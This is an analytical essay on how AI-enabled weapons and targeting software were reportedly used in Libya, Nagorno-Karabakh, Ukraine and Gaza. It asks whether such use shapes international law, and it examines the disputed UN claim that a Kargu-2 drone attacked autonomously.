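# Wartime Use of Military AI and the International Norms It Sets

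## Military AI, the four wars and the rules that apply

Military artificial intelligence is software that takes over work soldiers and intelligence analysts used to do, such as sorting drone footage, recognising a tank in a photograph, steering a munition or suggesting what to bomb. Reports of its use in combat have come from four recent wars, in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza. The ordinary law of war covered all four, but as of December 2026 no treaty has dealt specifically with weapons that choose their own targets.

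International rules grow partly out of what states do and what they will defend in public. When an army uses AI in war before states have agreed on rules for it, that use might shape the rules by making the practice look normal. It might also provoke a ban. Armies used landmines with so little restraint, and harmed so many civilians, that many governments negotiated treaties to restrict them and later to ban anti-personnel mines. Or the use of AI might change very little, while arms sales and diplomacy develop independently of it.

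### Three kinds of system

Arguments about "killer robots" tend to run together three things that work quite differently.

With a remotely piloted drone, people do nearly everything. The pilot watches a camera feed, picks the target and flies the drone into it or drops a munition on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people involved in a single strike by a first-person-view drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike.

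An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works to protect victims of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure heat, shape, sound, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile". Such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

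An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but it does not fire weapons, and a person formally makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen next and software that recommends what to do. One product can do all three.

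Two common terms can apply to more than one of these categories. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles an area until either it or its operator picks a target for it to crash into. Onboard terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, even if the radio link fails, usually towards something a person has already chosen. The ICRC does not consider "locking on" to a pre-defined target enough to make a weapon autonomous.

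Published accounts often ignore these differences. *Force Multipliers*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists first-person-view drones among the autonomous weapons in Ukraine. GIGA (2026), from a Hamburg research institute, includes the Switchblade and the Shahed-136 in a table of existing autonomous weapons but labels both "human in the loop". Counts of autonomous weapons based on lists like these will be far too high.

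Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in international forums either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The service adds that the US definition depends on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. The Pentagon's wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can attack without waiting for that operator.

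Even this careful definition leaves some cases unclear. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group" for it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's text doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

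### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy an artillery gun hidden in trees beside a farm track. People or machines have to find a possible target, identify it as a gun, choose it over other possible targets, approve the strike and carry it out. Blanchard and Bruun condense the wider process, as described in published military doctrine, into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. The five steps in this example belong to the second and third phases.

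| Step | Remotely piloted drone | AI decision-support system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot or analyst watches video | Software scans many feeds and flags the object | Weapon's sensors search an area |
| Identify | A person recognises the gun | Software proposes a label, which a person can check | Weapon matches sensor readings to a stored profile |
| Choose | A person picks it | Software ranks the options and a person picks | Weapon selects whatever matches |
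| Approve | Commander approves a strike on this gun | Commander approves, relying on what the software presents | Commander approves before activation, for a type of target in an area |
| Strike | Pilot steers, sometimes with terminal guidance | A separate weapon carries out the strike | Weapon attacks |

The main difference with an autonomous weapon is that the commander gives approval before the weapon has found anything. The commander accepts a type of target, an area and a length of time, and ICRC (2026) concludes that the user therefore "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck".

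Suppose the object is really a tractor. An autonomous weapon that mistakes it for a gun will attack it unless something intervenes. Decision-support software that makes the same mistake puts the tractor on a list, and the farmer is harmed only if a person accepts the entry and acts on it. That review is a real but limited safeguard, because the person sees what the software has filtered and ranked. If the software missed a family in the farmhouse, the person may never learn that they were there.

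The same equipment can also move between categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone as reportedly able to complete a whole mission alone, though Anduril said in 2023 that it waits for an operator's decision before attacking. This makes it harder to prove how a weapon was used in any of the four wars, because wreckage may show what the weapon could do but not necessarily how its operators had set it.

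CSIS argues that software able to select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon, regardless of which drone or missile carries the explosive. It wants to change the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update.

### Why "human in the loop" settles little

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by the role a person plays in an attack. "In the loop" means that a person must authorise each attack. "On the loop" means that the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene. The US armed forces did not base their policy on these terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed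 out that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's own standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

The larger problem is that "in the loop" describes a person's place in a process, but not what they can do there. Two officers may both be in the loop. One has half an hour, live video from a source the software did not process, a legal adviser in the room and a commander who accepts refusals. The other has a long list, a few moments for each name, no way to see why the software chose it, and superiors who want more strikes. Both click "approve", but only the first has human control in the sense that matters here, a real ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force.

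Blanchard and Bruun explain how human checks on military decision-support software can weaken. Armies buy the software partly for speed, which is one of its main attractions, but faster decisions leave less time for checking. People also tend to trust an automated output over their own reasoning, which researchers call automation bias. In the worst case, the operator passively approves recommendations, and the decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Supervisors "on" the loop face similar time pressure, and GIGA warns that their control may be illusory when the weapon acts faster than they can follow.

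In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC accepts that well-designed and properly used decision-support tools may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Treston Wheat, a risk analyst interviewed in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (Kirichenko, 2025), goes further and expects AI to "absolutely reduce civilian casualties" because it can notice details that a commander would miss. He offers no casualty data to support this forecast, and it is likely to come true only in offices like the first one, where somebody has time to use the extra information.

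### The four wars

The last column of the table rates the public evidence about the AI function itself. Showing that a drone was present on a battlefield is much easier than showing that it chose its own target.

| War | Dates | Main parties | Main AI-related system | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Civil war of 2014–2020; the disputed use dates from 2020 | UN-recognised government, backed by Turkey; forces of Khalifa Haftar | Kargu-2 loitering munition | Weak: a UN report described its use, but analysts and the maker disagree about its autonomy |
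| Nagorno-Karabakh | September–November 2020 | Azerbaijan; Armenia and local Armenian forces | Loitering munitions, including the Israeli Harop | Strong for their use; weak for attacks without an operator's choice |
| Ukraine | Full-scale invasion from 24 February 2022 | Russia; Ukraine | Drones with onboard terminal guidance; battlefield software such as Delta | Strong for both; thin for weapons that select their own targets |
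| Gaza | From October 2023 | Israel; Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups | Target-proposing software, including Habsora and Lavender | Strong that Israel used such software; moderate on how officers used it, which rests largely on press investigations |

Ukraine and Israel turned to AI for different reasons. In *From Ukraine to Gaza*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024) describe Ukraine as the weaker side in its war, trying to offset Russia's advantage in numbers, and Israel as the stronger side in its own, strengthening its technological lead.

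The evidence is weakest for fully autonomous weapons. CSIS states in one paper both that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Gaza case, probably the most discussed of the four, mainly concerns decision-support software. So if these wars are setting a precedent, it may be more about how much checking a person does before approving a strike than about whether a machine may strike alone.

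### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to any weapon, old or new. According to the ICRC, the people who use a system must comply with the law, not the system itself. Three rules govern the conduct of an attack.

Distinction means that soldiers may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The status of a person or object can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, and a sensor that identifies the vehicle by its shape will not detect the difference.

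The rule of proportionality forbids attacks, even on lawful targets, when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula exists for weighing the two, so the comparison takes judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computer models may crowd out that judgement and make civilian harm seem normal.

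The rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Calling off an attack is hard if the weapon has no working radio link.

The timing of approval makes all three rules harder to satisfy for autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with one begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. On that reading, a commander can comply only by keeping the area small, the time short and the permitted targets few. A government that holds that the attack begins when the weapon selects a target might accept looser limits.

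Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review, before any fighting, whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, and lawyers dispute whether the duty binds states outside it. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. The position is less clear for decision-support software, according to Blanchard and Bruun, although the ICRC wants reviews of software that forms part of a weapon or influences how soldiers use one. GIGA also objects that a system that keeps learning after the army fields it is no longer the one the reviewers approved. This is a serious objection, but it does not apply to systems that stop learning before deployment.

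### Treaty, custom, declaration, norm

The mine treaties bind the states that have joined them, but they cover only one crude type of autonomous weapon. No treaty covers the whole class. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting a text and, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, put off deciding whether it would be binding.

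Customary international law forms without a treaty, when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits them to. It then binds all states except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Using military AI in battle counts as behaviour but does not by itself show that states accept it as lawful. When a government hides or denies what its weapons did, other states have little to accept or reject.

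A voluntary declaration is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. For example, at a 2023 summit in The Hague, 57 countries endorsed a call to action on military AI that GIGA describes as explicitly non-binding. A social norm is a shared understanding, written or unwritten, of what conduct is acceptable. A state that breaks one risks criticism and lost trust even where no court could act.

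One kind of norm can turn into another, as when military practice supports the case for a treaty. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with a human supervisor. The ICRC wants a treaty that forbids autonomous weapons from targeting people, and it defends the proposal partly as "grounded in present practice". It adds that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone develops such weapons. If an army began using them openly and repeatedly, that alone would weaken the ICRC's argument from present practice.

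## How repeated use in war can become an international norm

An army may use a weapon for decades before diplomats meet to discuss it. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think many of the norms for its use form during those decades. On their account, engineers and soldiers have already settled how much human control is enough by the time governments debate the question. Routine military practice usually doesn't meet international lawyers' tests for when conduct becomes a legal rule. A weapon's use can also horrify people and lead to a ban.

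### Norms that nobody announces

Most scholars of international norms have studied how norms develop through public argument. Campaigners persuade a few governments that a practice is wrong, those governments persuade others, and eventually states write the norm down and tell their armies to follow it. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that what armies do can also come first and produce the norm. They separate "fundamental" norms about what is right, such as respect for human rights, from "procedural" norms about what works inside an organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders and keeping your own soldiers alive.

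Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers decide which tasks the machine performs and which the operator keeps. Each choice solves a practical problem, such as a missile that arrives too fast for a person to react.
2. Armed forces test the weapon, write procedures for it and train crews on it. After some years this is simply how people do the job.
3. Other armed forces see an advantage and feel pressure to keep up.
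4. People begin to treat the efficient way of using the weapon as the proper way.
5. Diplomats then argue about general principles, but existing weapons have already given those principles a practical meaning.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, but there is little evidence for it. Bode and Huelss rely mainly on American drone strikes, which officials defended as precise and safe for American troops. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of the strikes. Voters' approval of their own government's conduct is weak evidence that other states have come to see it as proper.

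Bode and Huelss also list military habits that work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them, and one analyst found "a cultural disinclination" to let software make attack decisions. Routine could therefore also produce restraint. Bode and Huelss judge that the pressure towards autonomy is stronger, but they do not measure either pressure.

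Bode went on to lead AutoNorms, a project with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council, which studied how military practice shapes norms in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) reports that the team observed UN meetings, talked to diplomats, read manufacturers' brochures and compared military systems with similar civilian ones. It could not watch exercises in Russia or China. The theory is about everyday practice, which secrecy makes hard to observe. Accidents therefore matter a lot to this research, because people talk and governments publish reports after a disaster.

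### Ten seconds to approve a target

Engineers began to automate air defence in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to respond. At least 89 states now operate such systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 of them and examined fatal mistakes involving four. Operators who once controlled engagements now supervise a screen, often with little to do until a target appears and they have seconds to decide.

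On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on the highest alert. According to the Revolutionary Guards, the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and could not reach their superiors for permission to fire. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, though that figure comes partly from the Guards, who had a motive to stress the time pressure. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts argue that this kind of snap decision is a normal part of operating air defences, and that blaming the crew draws attention away from the design of the system.

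More time to decide does not necessarily help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew had about a minute before it fired on a British Tornado jet. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training, and the army had cut back crew training because it trusted the automatic mode. Patriots shot down an American F-18 the following week. The two incidents killed three aircrew and were two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation.

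Operators also sometimes trust the machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about four minutes after first seeing it on radar, killing 290 people. Their Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but they believed it was descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, who had the same radar data, decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held his fire.

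These cases show that a person in the loop can have very little control, but not that states consider this acceptable. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains how it could become acceptable because states' agreements are vague. Governments have endorsed human control, oversight or judgement in several international texts without settling how much is enough. An official deciding whether a new weapon meets the standard is therefore likely to look at weapons already in service. With those weapons, giving a person a few seconds to say yes or no has passed as human control for decades, and few people in the debate on autonomous weapons treat air defence as a problem. A ten-second decision can become the benchmark even though nobody proposed it. Bode told Ruigrok that ten seconds is hardly enough to verify a target independently, and asked whether a person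 in that position controls anything or merely rubber-stamps the output.

Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, call the process by which repeated use becomes a norm "silent norm-making". They report that some states at the Geneva talks want to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems and portray older ones as acceptable. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, since it shows governments using established practice to limit what a future rule would cover. It also supports Bode's complaint in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023) that the debate treats autonomous weapons as a future problem although armies already use autonomous technologies.

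The accidents are weaker evidence than they seem, because armed forces changed their practices in response. After the 2003 shootdowns, new American rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", since ballistic missiles leave no time for such a request. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy carried out seven years of research and redesigned the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but object that they never led to a broader rethink of automation. That seems right, but a military that accepts a real disadvantage in order to slow its crews down has not treated the quick decision as good enough.

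It is also unclear how widely the benchmark applies. Governments may tolerate a ten-second decision about an incoming missile because waiting could mean losing the ship, but they might not tolerate one that fast before an air strike on a house.

Bode believes that the pattern extends to the kinds of systems used in recent wars. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, and the anti-personnel models she examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, so a street may look very different by the time one of them strikes. For decision-support software, she relies on a few well-reported cases, chiefly the American Project Maven and the software used in Ukraine and Gaza, and treats them as representative. This is a large assumption, because armies that use such software cautiously may have attracted less press coverage.

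### What customary law requires

A customary rule needs general practice and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, said in its 2018 conclusions on customary law that the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not be old.

Bode and Huelss concede that routine military conduct falls well short of both "dense" state practice and *opinio juris*. They wrote that even American drone strikes showed neither, and that only a very small number of states were working on the most advanced autonomous weapons.

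Acceptance as law is usually the harder part to prove. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that frequent or even habitual conduct is not enough, because states do many things out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. If an army says it lets software propose targets because the software is fast, it has given a military reason rather than a legal one. Its government may believe that the law permits approving a target in ten seconds, or it may never have considered the question.

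Secret use counts for even less. The Commission's commentary doubts that confidential conduct can contribute to custom until somebody reveals it.

A state that denies breaking a rule can strengthen that rule. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule. Similarly, a government that answers an accusation by insisting that a person approved every strike concedes that it has to prove human approval.

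But the same denial could lower the standard in practice. If the person who approved every strike had ten seconds for each, other governments would hear a commitment to human control and might also accept ten seconds as enough time for it. A lawyer who recorded support for the principle and Bode, who would record a weaker version of it, could both be right.

Practice can also have legal effects without creating a new custom. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, how the parties apply a treaty guides its interpretation if it shows that they agree on its meaning. The duty to take all "feasible" precautions might shrink in this way if armies generally came to treat a glance at a screen as all that is feasible. Widespread use of autonomous weapons would also help armies that want to use them by preventing a customary ban from forming. These armies do not need a customary right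 to use the weapons, because states may generally do what no rule forbids.

### Silence and protest

Other governments' reactions can help show acceptance, but silence is hard to interpret. The Commission treats a failure to react as possible evidence of acceptance only if it lasts over time, the silent states were in a position to respond, and the circumstances called for a response. To be in a position to respond, a state must know what happened, and a foreign ministry that has seen only conflicting press reports about a classified targeting program may not know enough. It may also keep quiet because the state using the program is an ally or sells it weapons, or because it wants the same option for its own forces. That last motive comes closest to acceptance, but it is still weak evidence of what the ministry believes the law to be.

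Protest is easier to interpret. If many states keep objecting to a practice, especially the states it affects most, nobody can credibly claim that states generally accept it as law. But an objection counts as a protest against military AI only if it concerns the AI's part in the decision. A government that condemns an air strike for killing civilians is relying on the ordinary law of war, and it might have said the same if officers had picked the target without AI.

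### Submarines and a rule that outlived its breaches

A weapon's use in war can also turn states against it. Bode and Huelss note that states comprehensively regulated and stigmatised chemical and nuclear weapons only after armed forces had used them in the world wars. The mine ban also came after decades of use. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers before they were fully operational. States also regulated submarines after their use in war, but the history of that rule is more complicated.

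Under the older law of naval warfare, a warship had to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine could hardly do that, because it had no room for survivors and even a lightly armed merchant ship might sink it on the surface. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, most extensively from February 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war.

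Governments responded by writing the rule into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936. These required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships, except when a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Germany accepted the protocol in 1936 but broke it in the Second World War, and its opponents did much the same. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

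Repeated breaches by powerful states did not abolish this rule, which the judges at Nuremberg treated as still in force in 1946. They found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol, partly because his crews sank neutral merchant ships without warning in declared zones. But they did not base his sentence on those violations, citing the British order and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. They also declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on British merchant ships, which Britain had armed and made part of its naval warning network.

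The rule survived, but it protected fewer ships, and the judges would not punish a breach that both sides had committed. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement by legal and naval experts, still applies the same rules to submarines as to surface ships. It also allows attacks on enemy merchant ships in several situations, such as when they sail in convoy with warships.

A lawyer can fairly cite this history as proof that repeatedly breaking a rule does not abolish it. Bode and Huelss could answer that submarine crews still learned to sink ships on sight, and that this working norm mattered more than the protocol to the sailors on those ships.

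The comparison with AI holds for the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, because an army that breaks them using software does not change them. The comparison is weaker for autonomy itself, because the Nuremberg judges had a specific text to uphold and no such text exists for autonomous weapons as a class. Years of open use probably could not repeal a treaty on these weapons if one existed, but might make one much harder to negotiate.

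### Five questions for each war

The same five questions apply to the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza. They concern what the AI does, such as selecting or proposing a target, rather than whether a drone was used.

| Question | Answer that supports norm-setting | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use repeated? | Forces used the same function many times, over months or in several units | One disputed incident, or reports that cannot separate the function from remote control |
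| Did the user justify it publicly? | The government acknowledged the function and said that the law permits it | The government hid or denied it |
| Did other states protest? | They knew, had reason to respond and stayed silent | Many objected to the machine's role itself |
| Did others imitate it? | Other forces adopted the practice and gave the war as a reason | They were developing it already, or bought the equipment but required stricter approval |
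| Did anyone write it into rules? | Manuals, rules of engagement or international texts permit it | New rules forbid it or demand more human checking |

Repeated use of a military technology, without public justification or imitation by other armies, shows only that the technology was available and useful. Public justification should count for more than repetition. Imitation is the easiest evidence to misread, because two armies that both face radio jamming and a shortage of pilots may arrive at the same design independently. Evidence of imitation therefore has to include an official or a document that names the earlier war as a reason.

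Suppose a force's use of an automated function goes wrong, and the force or its allies then insist on more human checking, as happened after the Patriot shootdowns. That would be the strongest evidence against the idea that wartime use makes a practice acceptable. A ban would also count against this idea, although the war would still have changed the norm.

No government will have announced an unspoken norm, so researchers need to look for evidence in the procedures themselves: how long operators get to decide, what they can see besides the software's output, and how often they reject its recommendations. Bode's argument gains a good deal of support if those standards fall from one war to the next while officials go on promising human control, and loses support if they hold steady or rise.

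## Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: what was used and what was proved

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. A UN panel made it in two sentences of a 548-page report, which gave no date or specific source for the attack and reported no deaths from it. Later in 2020, Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh and published many videos of its drone strikes. The videos clearly show the destruction, but not whether a person or a machine chose the targets.

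### Two sentences in a UN report

Khalifa Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli in April 2019. Turkey backed the UN-recognised government there with frigates, air-defence systems, military advisers and armed drones, in breach of a UN arms embargo. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive. The *Final report* (2021) of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya says that howitzers and rocket launchers supported the breakout from Tripoli. Armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The report says these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and calls this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

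The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge. Janes, a defence publisher, lists the Kargu with a range of 10 km and a flying time of more than 30 minutes. STM advertised both a manual and an autonomous mode.

Turkey had also supplied the Bayraktar TB2, a larger drone that a pilot flies by remote control. Because the Panel's first sentence uses the word "or", it would still be true if TB2s did all the hunting. The Panel also used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a label for loitering munitions in general, although many of these let an operator pick the target. It called the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition" in its list of embargo breaches and in the title of its annex on the drone.

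The second sentence is better evidence of autonomy. "Fire and forget" usually describes a missile that follows a target someone has already chosen. Adding "find" implies that the weapon also searches for the target. But the wording doesn't show whether the Panel knew how operators set the drones in Libya or was only repeating what the maker said the drones could do.

On 6 April 2020 the UN Panel also identified a Harpy among the arms that had reached the government's side. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that circles for hours and dives on any radar it detects, so "fire, forget and find" describes it at least as well as it describes the Kargu-2. The Panel credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which use radar. The Harpy can't be the whole explanation, because Haftar's side lost Pantsirs even when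 their crews relied on cameras instead of radar. But if the Panel partly had such weapons in mind, it was describing a decades-old kind of autonomy that targets radars rather than people.

The Panel did not report the facts needed to settle the question. It gave no date or place for any attack by a Kargu-2. Press reports put one in March 2020, apparently because the offensive began on 27 March, but the Panel's table dates its identification of the drone to 27 May. The Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone, or which mode the operators selected. The phrase "significant casualties" in the passage refers only to Pantsir air-defence systems.

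It is also unclear how the UN Panel knew this. Neither sentence has a footnote. The first refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic in a series that documents arms deliveries. A general note for that part of the report lists confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. The experts visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. The liaison officer for Haftar's army never answered their letters.

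The Panel's job was to find breaches of the embargo. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya was a breach whatever mode anybody used, so the Panel did not need to prove the mode. It was very thorough when its job required it to be. To show that one cargo ship had carried artillery to Tripoli, for example, it used testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board, a fuel receipt and gaps in the ship's tracking signal.

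### The denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel the attack at any point before the strike. The EurAsian Times reported that he said the drone's autonomous functions were limited to navigation and telling people, animals and vehicles apart. He said of autonomous attack, "We are not there yet."

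İsmail Demir, then Turkey's senior defence procurement official, also denied the claim, but he conceded that Turkey had the technology to do it. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that Turkish forces engage a target only after identifying it with complete certainty and that they have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor, in *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), that operators had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times. They said the drones flew themselves to the target area, and people on the ground then decided whether to strike.

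These accounts agree about the strike but differ about navigation. Demir said that people also control navigation, while Güleryüz and the military sources said that the drone navigates by itself. The difference may only reflect imprecise wording. A larger weakness is that Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, whereas the Panel was describing an offensive by the Libyan government's forces with Turkish advisers. Everyone who denied the claim also had an interest in doing so, and STM can explain how it designed the drone but can't easily vouch for every operator in a foreign war.

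In their denials, Turkish sources with no reason to invent it confirmed that the Kargu-2 flew in combat in Libya more than once. The remaining dispute is about which mode the drone was in, and outsiders have almost no way to resolve it. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare who helped to publicise the claim, pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, added that even opening up a captured weapon may not reveal what it can do. Mission logs or an operator's testimony might settle the question, but neither is public.

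The same commentary suggested an answer between the two extremes. The drones could probably detect moving objects on video, and perhaps distinguish people from cars, but they probably could not set priorities or apply the law of war. If they only locked on to targets and tracked them, they were more like heat-seeking missiles than a new kind of weapon. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence about as well as either side's account.

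### The legal questions

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought it misguided to argue over whether a robot had killed someone for the first time. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that the law requires the people who use the weapon to make sure it attacks only lawful targets, but does not require a person to make a judgement at the moment of the strike. Unlike the Harpy, the Kargu-2 is designed to attack people, so the main test is whether it can tell fighters from civilians. That is difficult in a civil war, where many fighters wear ordinary clothes. Nasu proposed letting the drone operate alone only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to make sure none are present.

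That solution does not help with retreating soldiers, the people the Panel described. They are still lawful targets while they run, but some may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. Nasu thought that software might recognise someone dropping a rifle, but it might miss someone who is unconscious, bleeding internally or unable to get rid of the weapon. A commander who launches the drone knowing that it cannot avoid attacking such people may in effect be ordering that nobody be allowed to surrender, which customary law forbids. Nasu did not say that this happened in Libya, and nobody could say so without knowing what mode the drone was in, where it was used and who the victims were.

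He also saw little use in a treaty banning such weapons, since existing law already prohibits any that cannot comply with it. The ICRC still wanted its ban on targeting people, but it apparently did not think that normal practice had changed. In a statement to the Geneva talks in August 2021, five months after the UN report, it described the use of existing autonomous weapons as "highly constrained" (reproduced in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

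### How a possibility became a "first"

The Panel's report came out in March 2021, but the Kargu-2 drew wide attention in late May, after articles in New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kallenborn, who wrote the Bulletin article, told The New York Times, in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), that the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had harmed someone while acting autonomously. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the newspaper that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted or what difference it made, and that loitering munitions were not new.

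Many other accounts dropped such qualifications. *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (Axios, 29 May 2021) stated in its first line that a drone able to choose its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and added "if confirmed" in the next. Connecticut Public (2021) ran an NPR story under a headline about a "first battlefield killing", although the story noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death. WRVO (2021) published the same text under a headline that did not mention a killing.

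In *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quoted the Panel's first sentence but replaced the piloted drones and the "or" with an ellipsis. The original sentence allowed for two kinds of weapon, but the shortened version mentioned only autonomous weapons. A column in The Daily Star, *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, credited the Panel with saying that the drones were in "autonomous mode", a phrase that does not occur in the passage.

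Even sceptical writers made mistakes. One of the better checks, which Rešlová reprints, was by James Vincent of The Verge. He correctly pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that robots killed anyone, but he took "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's soldiers instead of the Pantsirs. A later review from Utrecht University asked whether the Kargu-2 or other loitering munitions had caused the deaths, although the Panel had attributed no deaths to either.

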